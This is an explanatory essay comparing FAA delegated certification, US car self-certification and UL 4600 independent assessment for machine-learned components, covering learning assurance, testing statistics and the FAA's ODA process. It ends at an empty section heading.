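# Who certifies machine learning in aircraft and cars: delegated certification, self-certification and independent assessment

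## Who signs for safety and what the signature means

Certification is a statement, based on evidence, that a product meets a set of requirements, and a particular person or organisation signs it. Who signs varies widely between industries. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, authorises engineers employed by the manufacturers to make many of the judgements on its behalf. American car makers certify their own cars, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for a check by an assessor outside the development team. Manufacturers now want to use machine-learned software components under all three arrangements. The behaviour of these components comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, and they are unusually hard to inspect.

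### What certification consists of

Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reduces the subject to four questions. How should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? For an electric coffee pot, the requirement might be that nobody who touches the pot gets a shock. The evidence is a laboratory's report on some sample pots. Someone reviews the report and decides whether it shows that the pots meet the requirement. If it does, a named party issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. Surveillance, which means repeat checks on pots from the factory or the shop, covers next week's pots.

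Each of these steps can fail separately. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), NIST's primer on the subject, uses the same appliance to show how a requirement fails: a standard that covers the cord and leaves out the heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however careful the testing. The signature means that somebody answers for the judgement and that a regulator or a court can find them. It adds no fact about the pot and is not a guarantee. UL, the American safety organisation behind UL 4600, objected to a draft of the primer on this point, arguing that such checks provide assurance by giving makers an incentive to meet requirements, and that the draft wrongly implied more.

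ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for certification vocabulary, reserves "certification" for a statement by a third party, someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. It calls a maker's own statement a "declaration". American regulators use "certify" for both. The wider usage suits a comparison of cars with aircraft, because under the ISO/IEC definition American car makers do not certify their cars.

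In aviation, the company that wants approval has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA, or someone acting for it, has to find that it does. A finding of compliance is a formal determination that a design or part meets a particular regulation. At the end of a project, a company representative signs a separate statement. The FAA's *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011) prescribes its wording: "I certify that we have complied with all applicable requirements". Nobody who makes findings for the FAA may sign it, because vouching for the company is not an FAA function. A finding by the FAA or its delegates does not relieve the company of its responsibility.

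### Three ways of choosing the signer

In delegated certification, a government agency authorises a company's own engineers to read test reports and make findings in the agency's name. The FAA does this through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which a company runs a unit whose staff, called unit members, are paid by the company but make findings for the agency. According to the FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, a manufacturer's unit may make findings on a new design and issue certificates for individual aircraft, but may not issue the certificate for the design itself. The FAA delegates largely because of workload. In *Order 8110.4C* (2005), its instructions to staff on approving designs, it concedes that heavy workloads limit its own people to "a small fraction of the whole".

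Under self-certification, the coffee-pot company tests its own pot, decides that the results are good enough, labels it and starts selling. Merkel calls this by far the most common practice for products worldwide. Carnahan and Phelps say it is usual where a failure would do little harm, where the law punishes makers who sell bad products, or where someone can take those products off the market. A car that fails can do great harm, so the American system for cars has to rely on punishment and removal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles, says in *OVSC Mission* that it buys new cars from dealers, pays independent laboratories to test them, and investigates apparent failures. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for car makers, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the government tests cars and requires makers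 to report problems. That fairly describes what happens after cars are sold, but before then the maker alone signs for their safety.

In the remaining arrangement, the coffee-pot company writes a safety case and gives it to an independent assessor, someone who had no part in designing the pot. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, in this case a home kitchen. Its main claim, that the pot will not burn or shock the person using it, rests on smaller claims, such as that the element switches off when the pot boils dry, and each of those rests on a test or an analysis. The assessor looks for claims without evidence and for dangers the safety case leaves out, perhaps a toddler pulling on the cord. UL 4600 works this way. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety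 case must address but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. The independent assessor may even be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

| | Delegated certification (FAA) | Self-certification (US cars) | Independent assessment (UL 4600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Unit members sign findings for the FAA; the FAA issues the design certificate; the company signs its own statement of compliance | The manufacturer | The independent assessor, alongside the developer's self-audit |
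| Who employs the signer | The manufacturer employs the unit members; the government employs FAA staff | The manufacturer | The developer or an outside organisation |
| May the product go on sale before anyone outside has looked? | No, though FAA staff may have looked at only a small part of the evidence | Yes | Yes; the assessor may be an insider, and the standard itself cannot stop a sale |
| Who can withdraw permission | The FAA, which can revoke the design certificate or end the company's delegation | Nobody gave permission, so nobody can withdraw it; NHTSA can press for a recall | The assessor can take back its statement, which was never a permission to sell |
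| What happens after an accident | The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of the type | NHTSA can investigate; the maker must report and remedy safety defects | The developer has a safety case to correct; car law applies as to any other car |

The last two rows follow from who has the burden of proof. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's consent, which the agency can withdraw. The FAA describes delegation as "a privilege, not a right" and can suspend or terminate a company's authorisation. For aircraft already in service, the National Academies note, the agency issues airworthiness directives to correct unsafe conditions. A car maker needs no consent, so NHTSA has to build a case against a model already on the road. If the maker does not agree to a recall, the agency must make an initial decision and hold a public hearing before it can make a final decision that the car breaks the rules.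 Uncertainty about safety therefore counts against an aircraft maker before sale but in favour of a car maker afterwards. A UL 4600 assessment changes none of this for a self-driving car in the United States, where it is additional to the maker's own certification.

### Design, production, process and safety

A safety mark on a coffee pot could rest on any of four judgements, and people often take one for another.

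Approving a design means judging that the drawings and specifications meet the requirements, while confirming production means judging that each unit built matches the drawings. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* separates the two for aircraft. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate authorises a company to build duplicates once the FAA finds that they will conform to that design. An airworthiness certificate goes to an individual aircraft that conforms and is in condition for safe operation. A company that knowingly presents for certification an aircraft that departs from the approved design faces a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft.

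Neither judgement can replace the other. If a worker leaves the thermostat out of one pot, a sound design will not help whoever buys it. If the drawings put the thermostat in the wrong place, an inspector comparing pots with drawings will pass them all. The design judgement matters more for software, because a computer copies a program exactly and a mistake in it reaches every vehicle at once.

Checking a process is a third kind of judgement, about the organisation rather than the product. An auditor reads the company's procedures and confirms that its staff follow them. Carnahan and Phelps call this management-system certification, and a common example is certification to ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. A company could keep its test records in perfect order and still misread the results. Regulators with few staff still have reason to favour process checks, because one audit covers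 many products. The FAA wrote *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017) with three trade associations, AIA, AEA and GAMA. The guide encourages companies to reach a state in which the FAA relies on a judgement about the company, not the part, and accepts its compliance data without review by FAA staff or by designees, the people the agency authorises to act for it.

The fourth judgement, that the result is safe, is the one the public cares about, and it goes beyond compliance. Rules describe the hazards their writers knew of. When makers of small aeroplanes began using composite materials for the main structure in the 1980s, the existing rules did not fit, and the FAA had to write special conditions for individual projects until it revised the rules in 1993. Meeting every older rule would have shown very little about whether the new structure was strong enough. A safety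 case is meant to address the fourth judgement directly, by requiring the company to argue that its product is safe as well as show that it meets the requirements. However, the assessor has no fixed standard against which to measure that argument.

### Independence and capture

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, independence is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It concerns who can give the signer orders, stop their pay or end their contract. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. An engineer employed by the manufacturer may be impartial despite not being independent, and an independent outsider may hold a grudge against the company. People usually ask for independence because they can check it by reading a contract or an organisation chart, which they can't do for impartiality.

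Hiring an outside assessor does not guarantee independence. ISO/IEC counts a consultant who works on behalf of the maker and under its control as part of the maker. Merkel notes that laboratories and certifiers are independent by the usual test, because they have no interest in the sale of the product, such as a coffee pot, but they do have a financial interest in the assessment. The company pays for the assessment and can hire someone else next year. FAA unit members are in an odder position, because they work for the manufacturer but answer to the regulator for their findings.

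Regulatory capture is the drift of an overseer towards serving the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery, even in a formally independent body, and one way it can happen is through officials moving between regulator and industry. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, written while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes that killed 346 people, gives the example of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, who had earlier left the agency to work for an industry association that argued Boeing's case, and later returned. Bahrami is also listed among the people who prepared the 2017 guide, as a vice-president of one of the trade associations. This is not evidence of a corrupt decision, and the Brookings analysis suggests only that such incentives may have influenced some managers. Capture is hard to prove because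 an official who has come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable will sincerely believe that each decision was right on its merits.

### When outsiders cannot read the evidence

For a coffee pot, the choice of signer matters little, because anyone who doubts the label can buy a pot, boil it dry and see whether the element switches off. The maker knows this, so a false label is unlikely to be worth the risk. NHTSA applies the same principle when it buys cars from dealers and crash-tests them, since the tests do not depend on the maker's good faith. Merkel makes the general point that other people can verify or challenge a public attestation, and the threat of a challenge does much to keep signers honest.

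That threat weakens as the evidence becomes harder to read. If judging a flight-control system takes years of experience with it, a reviewer without that experience can confirm little more than that the analysis exists and has the right headings. The Brookings paper lists technical complexity among the conditions in which delegation tends to go wrong, along with scarce resources, political influence and a company's incentive to withhold information. It also cites an expert task force that found the FAA had "limited experience and knowledge" of key parts of the 737 MAX. When outsiders cannot check the work, they rely on the signer's competence and candour, so it matters a great deal who pays the signer and who can overrule them.

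The people best able to interpret difficult safety evidence are usually those who produced it. This is the standard argument for delegation, and an independent assessor who does not understand the system offers little protection. But the complexity that makes a company's engineers the most capable signers also makes their conflicts of interest the hardest to detect.

Some analysts argue that manufacturers' self-interest solves the problem, at least in aviation. Crashes tend to come soon after a mistake, investigators study them thoroughly, and the company gets the blame, so cutting corners is against its interest. The 737 MAX is a strong counterexample, since the prospect of a crash and the blame for it did not keep Boeing from cutting corners. The argument is weaker still where harm takes decades to appear or nobody can trace it to a cause.

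Even the engineers who trained a machine-learned component cannot point to the line of code that makes it mistake a shadow for a pedestrian. Their main advantage over an outsider is knowing what data they used, which tests they ran and which results they left out of the file.

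## What a signer can check in a machine-learned component

Aircraft makers already certify a lot of software, and their method explains why neural networks are hard to certify. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software by what would happen if it failed. At level A a failure could destroy the aircraft, at level C it would noticeably add to the crew's work, and at level D the effect would be minor. More serious levels require more evidence. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, accept the standard.

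### How a reviewer follows conventional software

Suppose the software must sound a horn when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers write this as a requirement and break it into smaller ones, such as reading the altitude and comparing it with 500, until a programmer can turn each into a few lines of code. A reviewer then follows the links from the requirement to its code and tests. The reviewer also traces the code back to the requirements, and the company must justify or remove any line that serves none.

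The tests have to exercise the code as well as the requirement. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a horn that sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up, that takes three tests: low with the gear up (horn), low with the gear down (silence) and high with the gear up (silence). If some code never runs during testing, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Engineers also test equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

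This gives the signer a file in which a competent outsider can look up the written reason for any line, but it does not prove that the horn will always work.

### Why tracing stops at the weights

Unlike the horn, a camera system that finds the runway can't be built from written rules, because nobody can write "recognise a runway" as a set of rules about pixels. Engineers instead use a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the network's outputs match thousands of labelled pictures. A reviewer can trace the code that runs the network, which is fairly short, but everything the system has learned about runways is in the weights, often millions of numbers that no engineer chose.

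*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how machine learning affects each part of the conventional review. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all companies that want such components approved. The trace has no clear starting point, because the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written requirements, and no useful end point, because nobody can interpret the individual weights. Code coverage is no longer informative, because every picture exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can score 100%.

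The networks that aircraft makers are proposing are hard to check because nobody has a description of a network's behaviour that is simpler than the network itself. A reviewer therefore cannot work out from the network's file which pictures will produce a wrong answer. People often attribute the problem to randomness instead. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards committee on AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. This is misleading for the proposed networks, because engineers freeze the weights after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since similar inputs get consistent answers.

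### Evidence for a runway detector

EASA uses learning assurance instead of line-by-line review. The company has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, so that the component performs as required and handles new inputs. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean, describes this process as a W. The conventional process is a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for data and training, with an independent check of both.

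Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway during a landing approach and outlines it on a screen, so that pilots can compare the outline with their other instruments. The example is realistic, because a photograph in Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* shows Daedalean testing landing guidance in a small jet.

The company first states the operating conditions in which the detector should work. These might be paved runways at least 30 metres wide, daylight, visibility of five kilometres or more, and a normal descent from three nautical miles out. The network will still produce outputs outside those limits, so the signer needs to know what the system does with them. A pilot who knows nothing about neural networks can point out that the list omits low sun on wet tarmac, or the large crosses that airports paint on closed runways.

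**Data.** The signer then has to judge whether the pictures suit those conditions. EASA's guidance calls for correct labels and for datasets without critical gaps or biases. A reviewer can easily check labels by sampling. If 500 pictures drawn at random contain no wrong label, the true error rate is very probably below 0.6%. Gaps are harder to find. Five relevant conditions, such as surface or light, with four variants each make 1,024 combinations. A set of 100,000 pictures could leave hundreds of them empty, because test flights tend to use a few airports in good weather. The reviewer can count the empty combinations, but only for conditions that someone has listed.

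Training records let a reviewer confirm that the network in the aircraft is the one the company trained, on the data it described. EASA wants a documented chain from the raw pictures to the final model, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source. The company trains the network on powerful computers on the ground, then converts it to run on a small one in the aircraft, often by rounding the weights, and must show that the conversion did not degrade it. A careful outsider can do all of these checks and could even repeat the training. But the records may not cover the networks the company discarded. If engineers trained forty and submitted the one with the best score, that score is partly luck, and an outsider who sees only one set of records can't know about the other thirty-nine.

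**Held-out tests.** The company keeps some pictures out of training and tests the detector on them. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on such a test can make people overconfident, because it assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected. An average also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Failing to find a runway does little harm if the pilots can see it, but outlining a taxiway as the runway could kill people. Ellis and colleagues make the same point about cars, where an unnecessary stop is much less harmful than hitting a pedestrian.

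Counting test pictures also overstates how much has been tested. A camera that takes twenty pictures a second collects 100,000 of them in about 83 minutes. If they come from fifty approaches, the signer has much closer to fifty independent tests than to 100,000, because neighbouring pictures show the same runway in the same light. EASA therefore says that, besides reporting a score, the company must test how the detector responds to noise and other small disturbances, and put a number on how much worse it might do on new pictures. Finding practical ways to do this was a large part of MLEAP, a research project for EASA that studied data representativeness, generalisation and robustness.

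EASA wants systems to record data in service, to catch declining performance and to help accident investigators. The aircraft can also carry a runtime monitor, an ordinary program that compares the runway outlined by the camera system with the position in the navigation database and blanks the screen if the two disagree. A reviewer can trace the monitor as they would any conventional software, which makes it the easiest part of the system to sign for. But if the satellite position always overrides the camera, the camera can no longer reveal an error in the satellite position. Pilots are a further check, though EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that pilots also need training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

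### What regulators have written and approved

EASA has gone furthest in writing this down. It published its first guidance for machine learning in December 2021, after it began receiving proposals to put neural networks in aircraft. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) then made the guidance a formal condition for small aeroplanes, so a company that embeds a trained network must meet each applicable objective. EASA published a second edition of the guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026. The third extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that may run without a person watching.

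The guidance is not yet a general rule. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

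Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially consider only components below levels A and B that learn offline from labelled examples. A company cannot lower a component's level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. Our runway detector might qualify as an aid to pilots, but not as the sole guide for an automatic landing in fog.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee dates from 2019. In August 2025 it planned to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but in October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B.

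The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a strategy and does not set certification requirements. It favours starting with low-risk functions and distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Only learned systems are candidates for early approval. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel, which limits how much a manufacturer's own unit members can decide on their own.

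The two regulators also disagree about what a signer should look at. The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on the development process and covers too little about the finished network. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties it wants companies to measure on the network itself, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. But these measurements are only as reliable as the pictures used to make them, so the signer still depends on the company's process for collecting those pictures.

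ISO, the international standards organisation, published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. The older car standards are ISO 26262, which deals with hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, judge these two insufficient for highly automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI components, much as the aviation guidance does. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. No American law requires a car maker to follow it.

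Regulators may not yet have approved any machine-learned function that matters to safety. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that regulators had certified no safety-critical AI for civil aviation. The leading candidate was a Daedalean system that uses cameras to spot other aircraft. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that the company was seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA. It had passed two of the four audits that regulators use to follow a software project from planning to completion, and expected to finish by the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager later spoke of early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. When EASA described its AI work to other regulators in September 2026, it listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

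The FAA has got as far as agreeing with Collins Aerospace, in a formal paper, on what evidence would show that a small neural network complies. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function that Collins chose so that a mistake would have little effect. To reach the agreement, Collins gave the FAA an account of the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The agreement covers only this function and does not certify any product that contains it.

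### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can read the weights, one might hope to run the component for long enough to be sure. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e* to the power of −*rn*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the signer needs a test so long that a component failing at rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly:

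*e*^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to counts of independent trials, and the 0.6% for 500 labels came from it. Fifty approaches without an error show only that the runway detector fails on fewer than about 6% of approaches.

For large aeroplanes, each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure or a change to the software. That is some 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day.

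No one tests conventional software to that level of reliability either. Regulators ask for more rigorous development at level A and accept it in place of a measured failure rate, which is reasonable only because reviewers can trace the code. Reviewers can't trace a neural network this way, and its failure rate is no easier to measure, which largely explains why EASA and the standards committee have stopped at level C.

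Engineers can reduce the testing burden by surrounding the network with other systems. Suppose the runway detector gives a dangerously wrong outline once in 100,000 hours, and a conventional monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Together they fail once in a billion hours, but confirming the detector's error rate takes only 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could do in ten months. This calculation holds only if the monitor does not tend to fail in the same situations as the network. A second neural network would be a poor monitor because two networks trained on similar images may well fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

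Cars seem more promising because people crash them fairly often. NHTSA's recent estimates put the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive roughly 250 to 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better than that average. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. In the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

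The mileage matches the threshold almost exactly, but the threshold assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts even though few people would blame the Waymo. With one death, the required distance rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, or around 400 million miles. Even a fleet exactly twice as safe as the average driver would have only about a one-in-five chance of completing 250 million miles without a death.

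The injury figure is much stronger evidence, because injuries are far more common than deaths and the analysis compares Waymo with human drivers in similar conditions. The national death rate includes rural highways and drunk drivers, so it is a poor comparison for a city taxi. Even so, a system that cuts injury crashes by four-fifths seems unlikely to cause more deaths, though a rare and severe type of failure could have that effect.

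Waymo also changed its software during the 270 million miles, so they come from a series of different releases. If the current release had driven 30 million miles without a death, those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 10 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the national average. Miles from earlier releases are also evidence, but their weight depends on how similar the releases are, and the company is the best judge of that.

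### What the signer takes on trust

Testing alone therefore cannot show that a safety-critical learned component meets the required level. Whether the signer is an FAA engineer, an outside assessor or a manufacturer's own unit member, the rest of the case has to come from the developer's data and tools and from what the developer chooses to disclose.

Tools are easy to overlook. If a program labelled the runway pictures automatically and consistently drew the edge a metre too far left, the network would learn the same error, and the held-out test would score it as correct because the same program produced the test labels. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which is a lot of work for 100,000 labels. Otherwise, the company should qualify the tool to a standard that reflects the risk.

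An outsider's best defence is to collect some evidence independently. An assessor who flew 300 approaches at airports of their own choosing, and kept the pictures secret from the company, would have a test that nobody could have tuned the network to pass. Zero failures would show only that the failure rate is below 1% per approach, which is far too weak to prove that a detector a crew relies on is safe. But the test would be a good check on the company's honesty. If the company had reported one failure in 10,000 approaches and the assessor found six in 300, the assessor would have good reason to doubt the rest of the file.

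A unit member can ask a colleague informally how many networks the team tried, and will probably get an honest answer. Whether the member can then refuse to sign depends on the job rather than the evidence. What outsiders can check depends largely on the access they can demand. EASA's list of questions for regulators includes which documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which material they can review directly.

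### What retraining does to a signature

A signature covers one version of a component. When conventional software is updated, the signer can recheck only the parts the change could affect, because the links between requirements, code and tests show which parts those are. If engineers raise the horn's threshold from 500 to 600 feet, the reviewer can find the lines that use that number and repeat only the tests that depend on them.

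When a company retrains a network, the reviewer can't tell from the change itself which behaviours it has affected. Suppose a runway detector does badly on snow, and the company retrains it with 5,000 more snowy pictures. Every weight may shift a little. The new version will probably be better on snow, but it may be worse on pale concrete in bright sun. The reviewer can't rule that out without testing, so the company has to run the whole set of tests again. If the engineers chose the new pictures by studying failures in the held-out test set, that set is no longer an impartial test, and they need a new one.

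Under EASA's guidance, a company that changes the computer running the network, or the tools it used to develop it, must analyse the effects and work out which objectives to reassess, even if the training stays the same. The earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The FAA insists on fixed weights for early approvals for the same reason, since a network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one somebody had signed for.

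Some of the evidence from the old version can still apply to the new one. The company can feed recorded approaches to both versions and examine every case where they disagree. If a million past approaches produce a handful of disagreements, and the new version is right each time, the signer has good grounds for relying on much of the earlier record. This works for a detector because its outputs do not change what the camera saw. It works less well for a driving system, because a car that brakes earlier changes what the driver behind does next, and the recording cannot show that. The developer then has to rely on simulation, so the signer must also trust the developer's simulator.

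## How the FAA delegates certification to manufacturers

In American aviation, the person who decides how far to trust a manufacturer's evidence usually works for the manufacturer. Congress has permitted this since at least 1958, when it created the FAA. Under section 44702(d) of the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the head of the agency may delegate to "a qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason. It can also reopen a single decision, whether or not anyone has complained, and must change or reverse it if it is unreasonable or unwarranted. In practice, though, the FAA is unlikely to reopen a decision unless it knows about it and has some reason to doubt it.

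In 2018, weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress widened the FAA's authority to delegate, according to Brookings. The new section 44736 required the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety.

The programme's legal basis is part 183, subpart D of the aviation rules, available online as eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005). The regulation is short, and most of the working detail is in an FAA order that both agency staff and the companies must follow. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018) dates from 2013 and was last revised in 2018. The agency issued a replacement, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), in October 2025 and cancelled the old order in March 2026. The main changes concern how the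 FAA oversees the units and how it protects their members from pressure.

### From individual designees to company units

For decades the FAA delegated mainly to individuals. It appointed experienced engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, as designated engineering representatives, and each had an advisor at the agency. According to *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, a representative might work with the same FAA engineers for years and build mutual trust. Older schemes also let some companies approve particular kinds of work, such as alterations. The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 to put organisations under one set of rules, and it has since encouraged companies to move individual designees' work into their ODA units. The current order, quoted in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA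 Procedures for Part 135* (2025), gives the reason that the FAA can manage organisations more efficiently than a large number of individuals.

Under ODA, the company chooses the people who will act for the FAA. The 2013 order required the agency to check its records for signs that a candidate lacked judgement or integrity, and to review the company's choices for at least two years, after which it expected to stop. Engineers normally needed experience of working directly with the FAA, but time spent in a company's unit counted instead. An engineer could therefore learn how to act for the FAA entirely from colleagues, without having worked with the agency. The 2020 Act that followed the 737 MAX crashes restored the FAA's say in who joins the units that certify aircraft designs.

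The programme also put a company employee between the signer and the agency. An individual representative could go to an FAA advisor, but a unit member's main source of guidance is the ODA administrator, who runs the unit for the company. Under the 2013 order, the company was responsible for administering unit members, and FAA staff needed to assess an individual's work only as a way of assessing the organisation. Staff could talk to a unit member about a finding, but had to take questions about schedules or corrective actions to the administrator first.

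Manufacturers already paid many of the individual representatives, so the conflict of interest existed before ODA. But ODA weakened the personal relationships between FAA engineers and signers, through which an engineer might notice that a signer was unusually reluctant about a project.

### How a design change goes through the system

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit a lighter latch to the cargo doors of an airliner it already builds. If the latch failed at altitude, the door could blow open, and the sudden loss of pressure could bring down the aircraft.

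The company first writes a certification plan, which lists the regulations that apply to the latch and how the company will show that the latch meets each one. The plan might promise a strength test, an analysis of what happens if one part breaks, and a demonstration that a cockpit light comes on when the latch isn't fully closed. The company then tells its FAA oversight team, the engineers and inspectors assigned to supervise it, what it intends to do and recommends which findings the FAA should make for itself. The team does not automatically learn about the designs that the company's engineers rejected, or about disagreements over the one they chose. It also may not learn who will review the evidence, because since 2014 the FAA has let companies leave the names of unit members off the plan's checklist and supply other information instead.

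For some changes, the company does not have to notify the FAA in advance. Under the 2013 order, the unit approved these changes and the company listed them in a quarterly report, so the FAA might not learn of a change until three months after its delegates had approved it.

If the latch does need a notification, the oversight team decides which findings the FAA will make itself. Unit members may not issue an approval until the FAA has made those findings, which gives the agency a veto. However, the team had to give the company its reasons for keeping a finding, which added some work. Since 2020, where a failure could be catastrophic, the law has also allowed the FAA to delegate only routine tasks until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. For the latch, the FAA would have to consider whether a busy crew would notice the light.

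The team makes these choices early, from the company's description of the latch. If the engineers later add an electric motor that can open the latch, the choices may no longer make sense, but the team can reconsider them only if somebody tells it about the change. Something like this happened with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes.

Before the strength test, an inspector from the unit checks that the test latch matches the drawings and that the engineers have set up the rig as planned. The company's project engineers run the test and write a report, which a structures specialist from the unit reads. Structural parts of airliners generally have to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. If the latch breaks at 1.4 times that load, the specialist should refuse to approve it, and the engineers will have to make it thicker.

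This review brings out most of what an outsider would want to know about the latch, but little of that reaches the FAA. The test reports stay in the company's files. The FAA can inspect them at any time, but under the 2013 order its own file on such a project contained only what the company had submitted, the team's replies, the findings the team had reserved and a record of the approval. An FAA engineer would therefore have to know that the first test report existed in order to ask for it.

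When the thicker latch passes, the unit member signs a finding that it complies. The regulation requires the company to keep the data and records behind an approval for as long as it holds its authorisation, but does not require it to keep records of a refusal. Unless the company's manual requires those records too, an FAA auditor might find a complete record of the test that passed and nothing about the unit member who rejected the first latch or the manager who asked that person to reconsider. Since 2016 the FAA has also allowed certain design approvals to rest on the company's own showing of compliance, without a unit member's signature.

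The FAA audits the unit separately from any one project. The 2013 order required the company to audit its own unit at least once a year, including the accuracy of each member's work, and to send the FAA the report within 14 days. The oversight team read these reports and checked a sample of completed projects, which might not include the latch. It also inspected each unit at fixed intervals.

According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the new order replaces fixed inspections with risk-based surveillance, spread over one to four years depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its work. For each delegated function, the FAA multiplies the severity of a mistake by its likelihood, which it judges by the number of known problems the company has not yet fixed. This method sensibly directs inspectors towards companies that are slow to fix problems. But a unit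 whose members had stopped reporting problems would have few known ones left to fix, and could look safer than a unit whose members kept reporting them.

If the latch fits within the airliner's existing design certificate, the unit can approve the change without the FAA issuing anything. If the latch is part of a new version of the aircraft, such as one with a longer fuselage, only the FAA can issue the amended type certificate, and it relies largely on findings its own staff have not reviewed. The 2013 order required FAA staff to take part in the final certification meeting only for entirely new types, not for new versions of existing aircraft. Once the design is approved, unit members can issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft fitted with the latch.

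The FAA gets better information once the aircraft is in service. Under the 2013 order, a company had to tell the agency within 24 hours if something its unit had approved might be unsafe, and normally had 30 days to report the cause and propose a correction. Airlines and their mechanics, who don't work for the manufacturer, would also find any latch that was cracking.

### Safeguards inside the company

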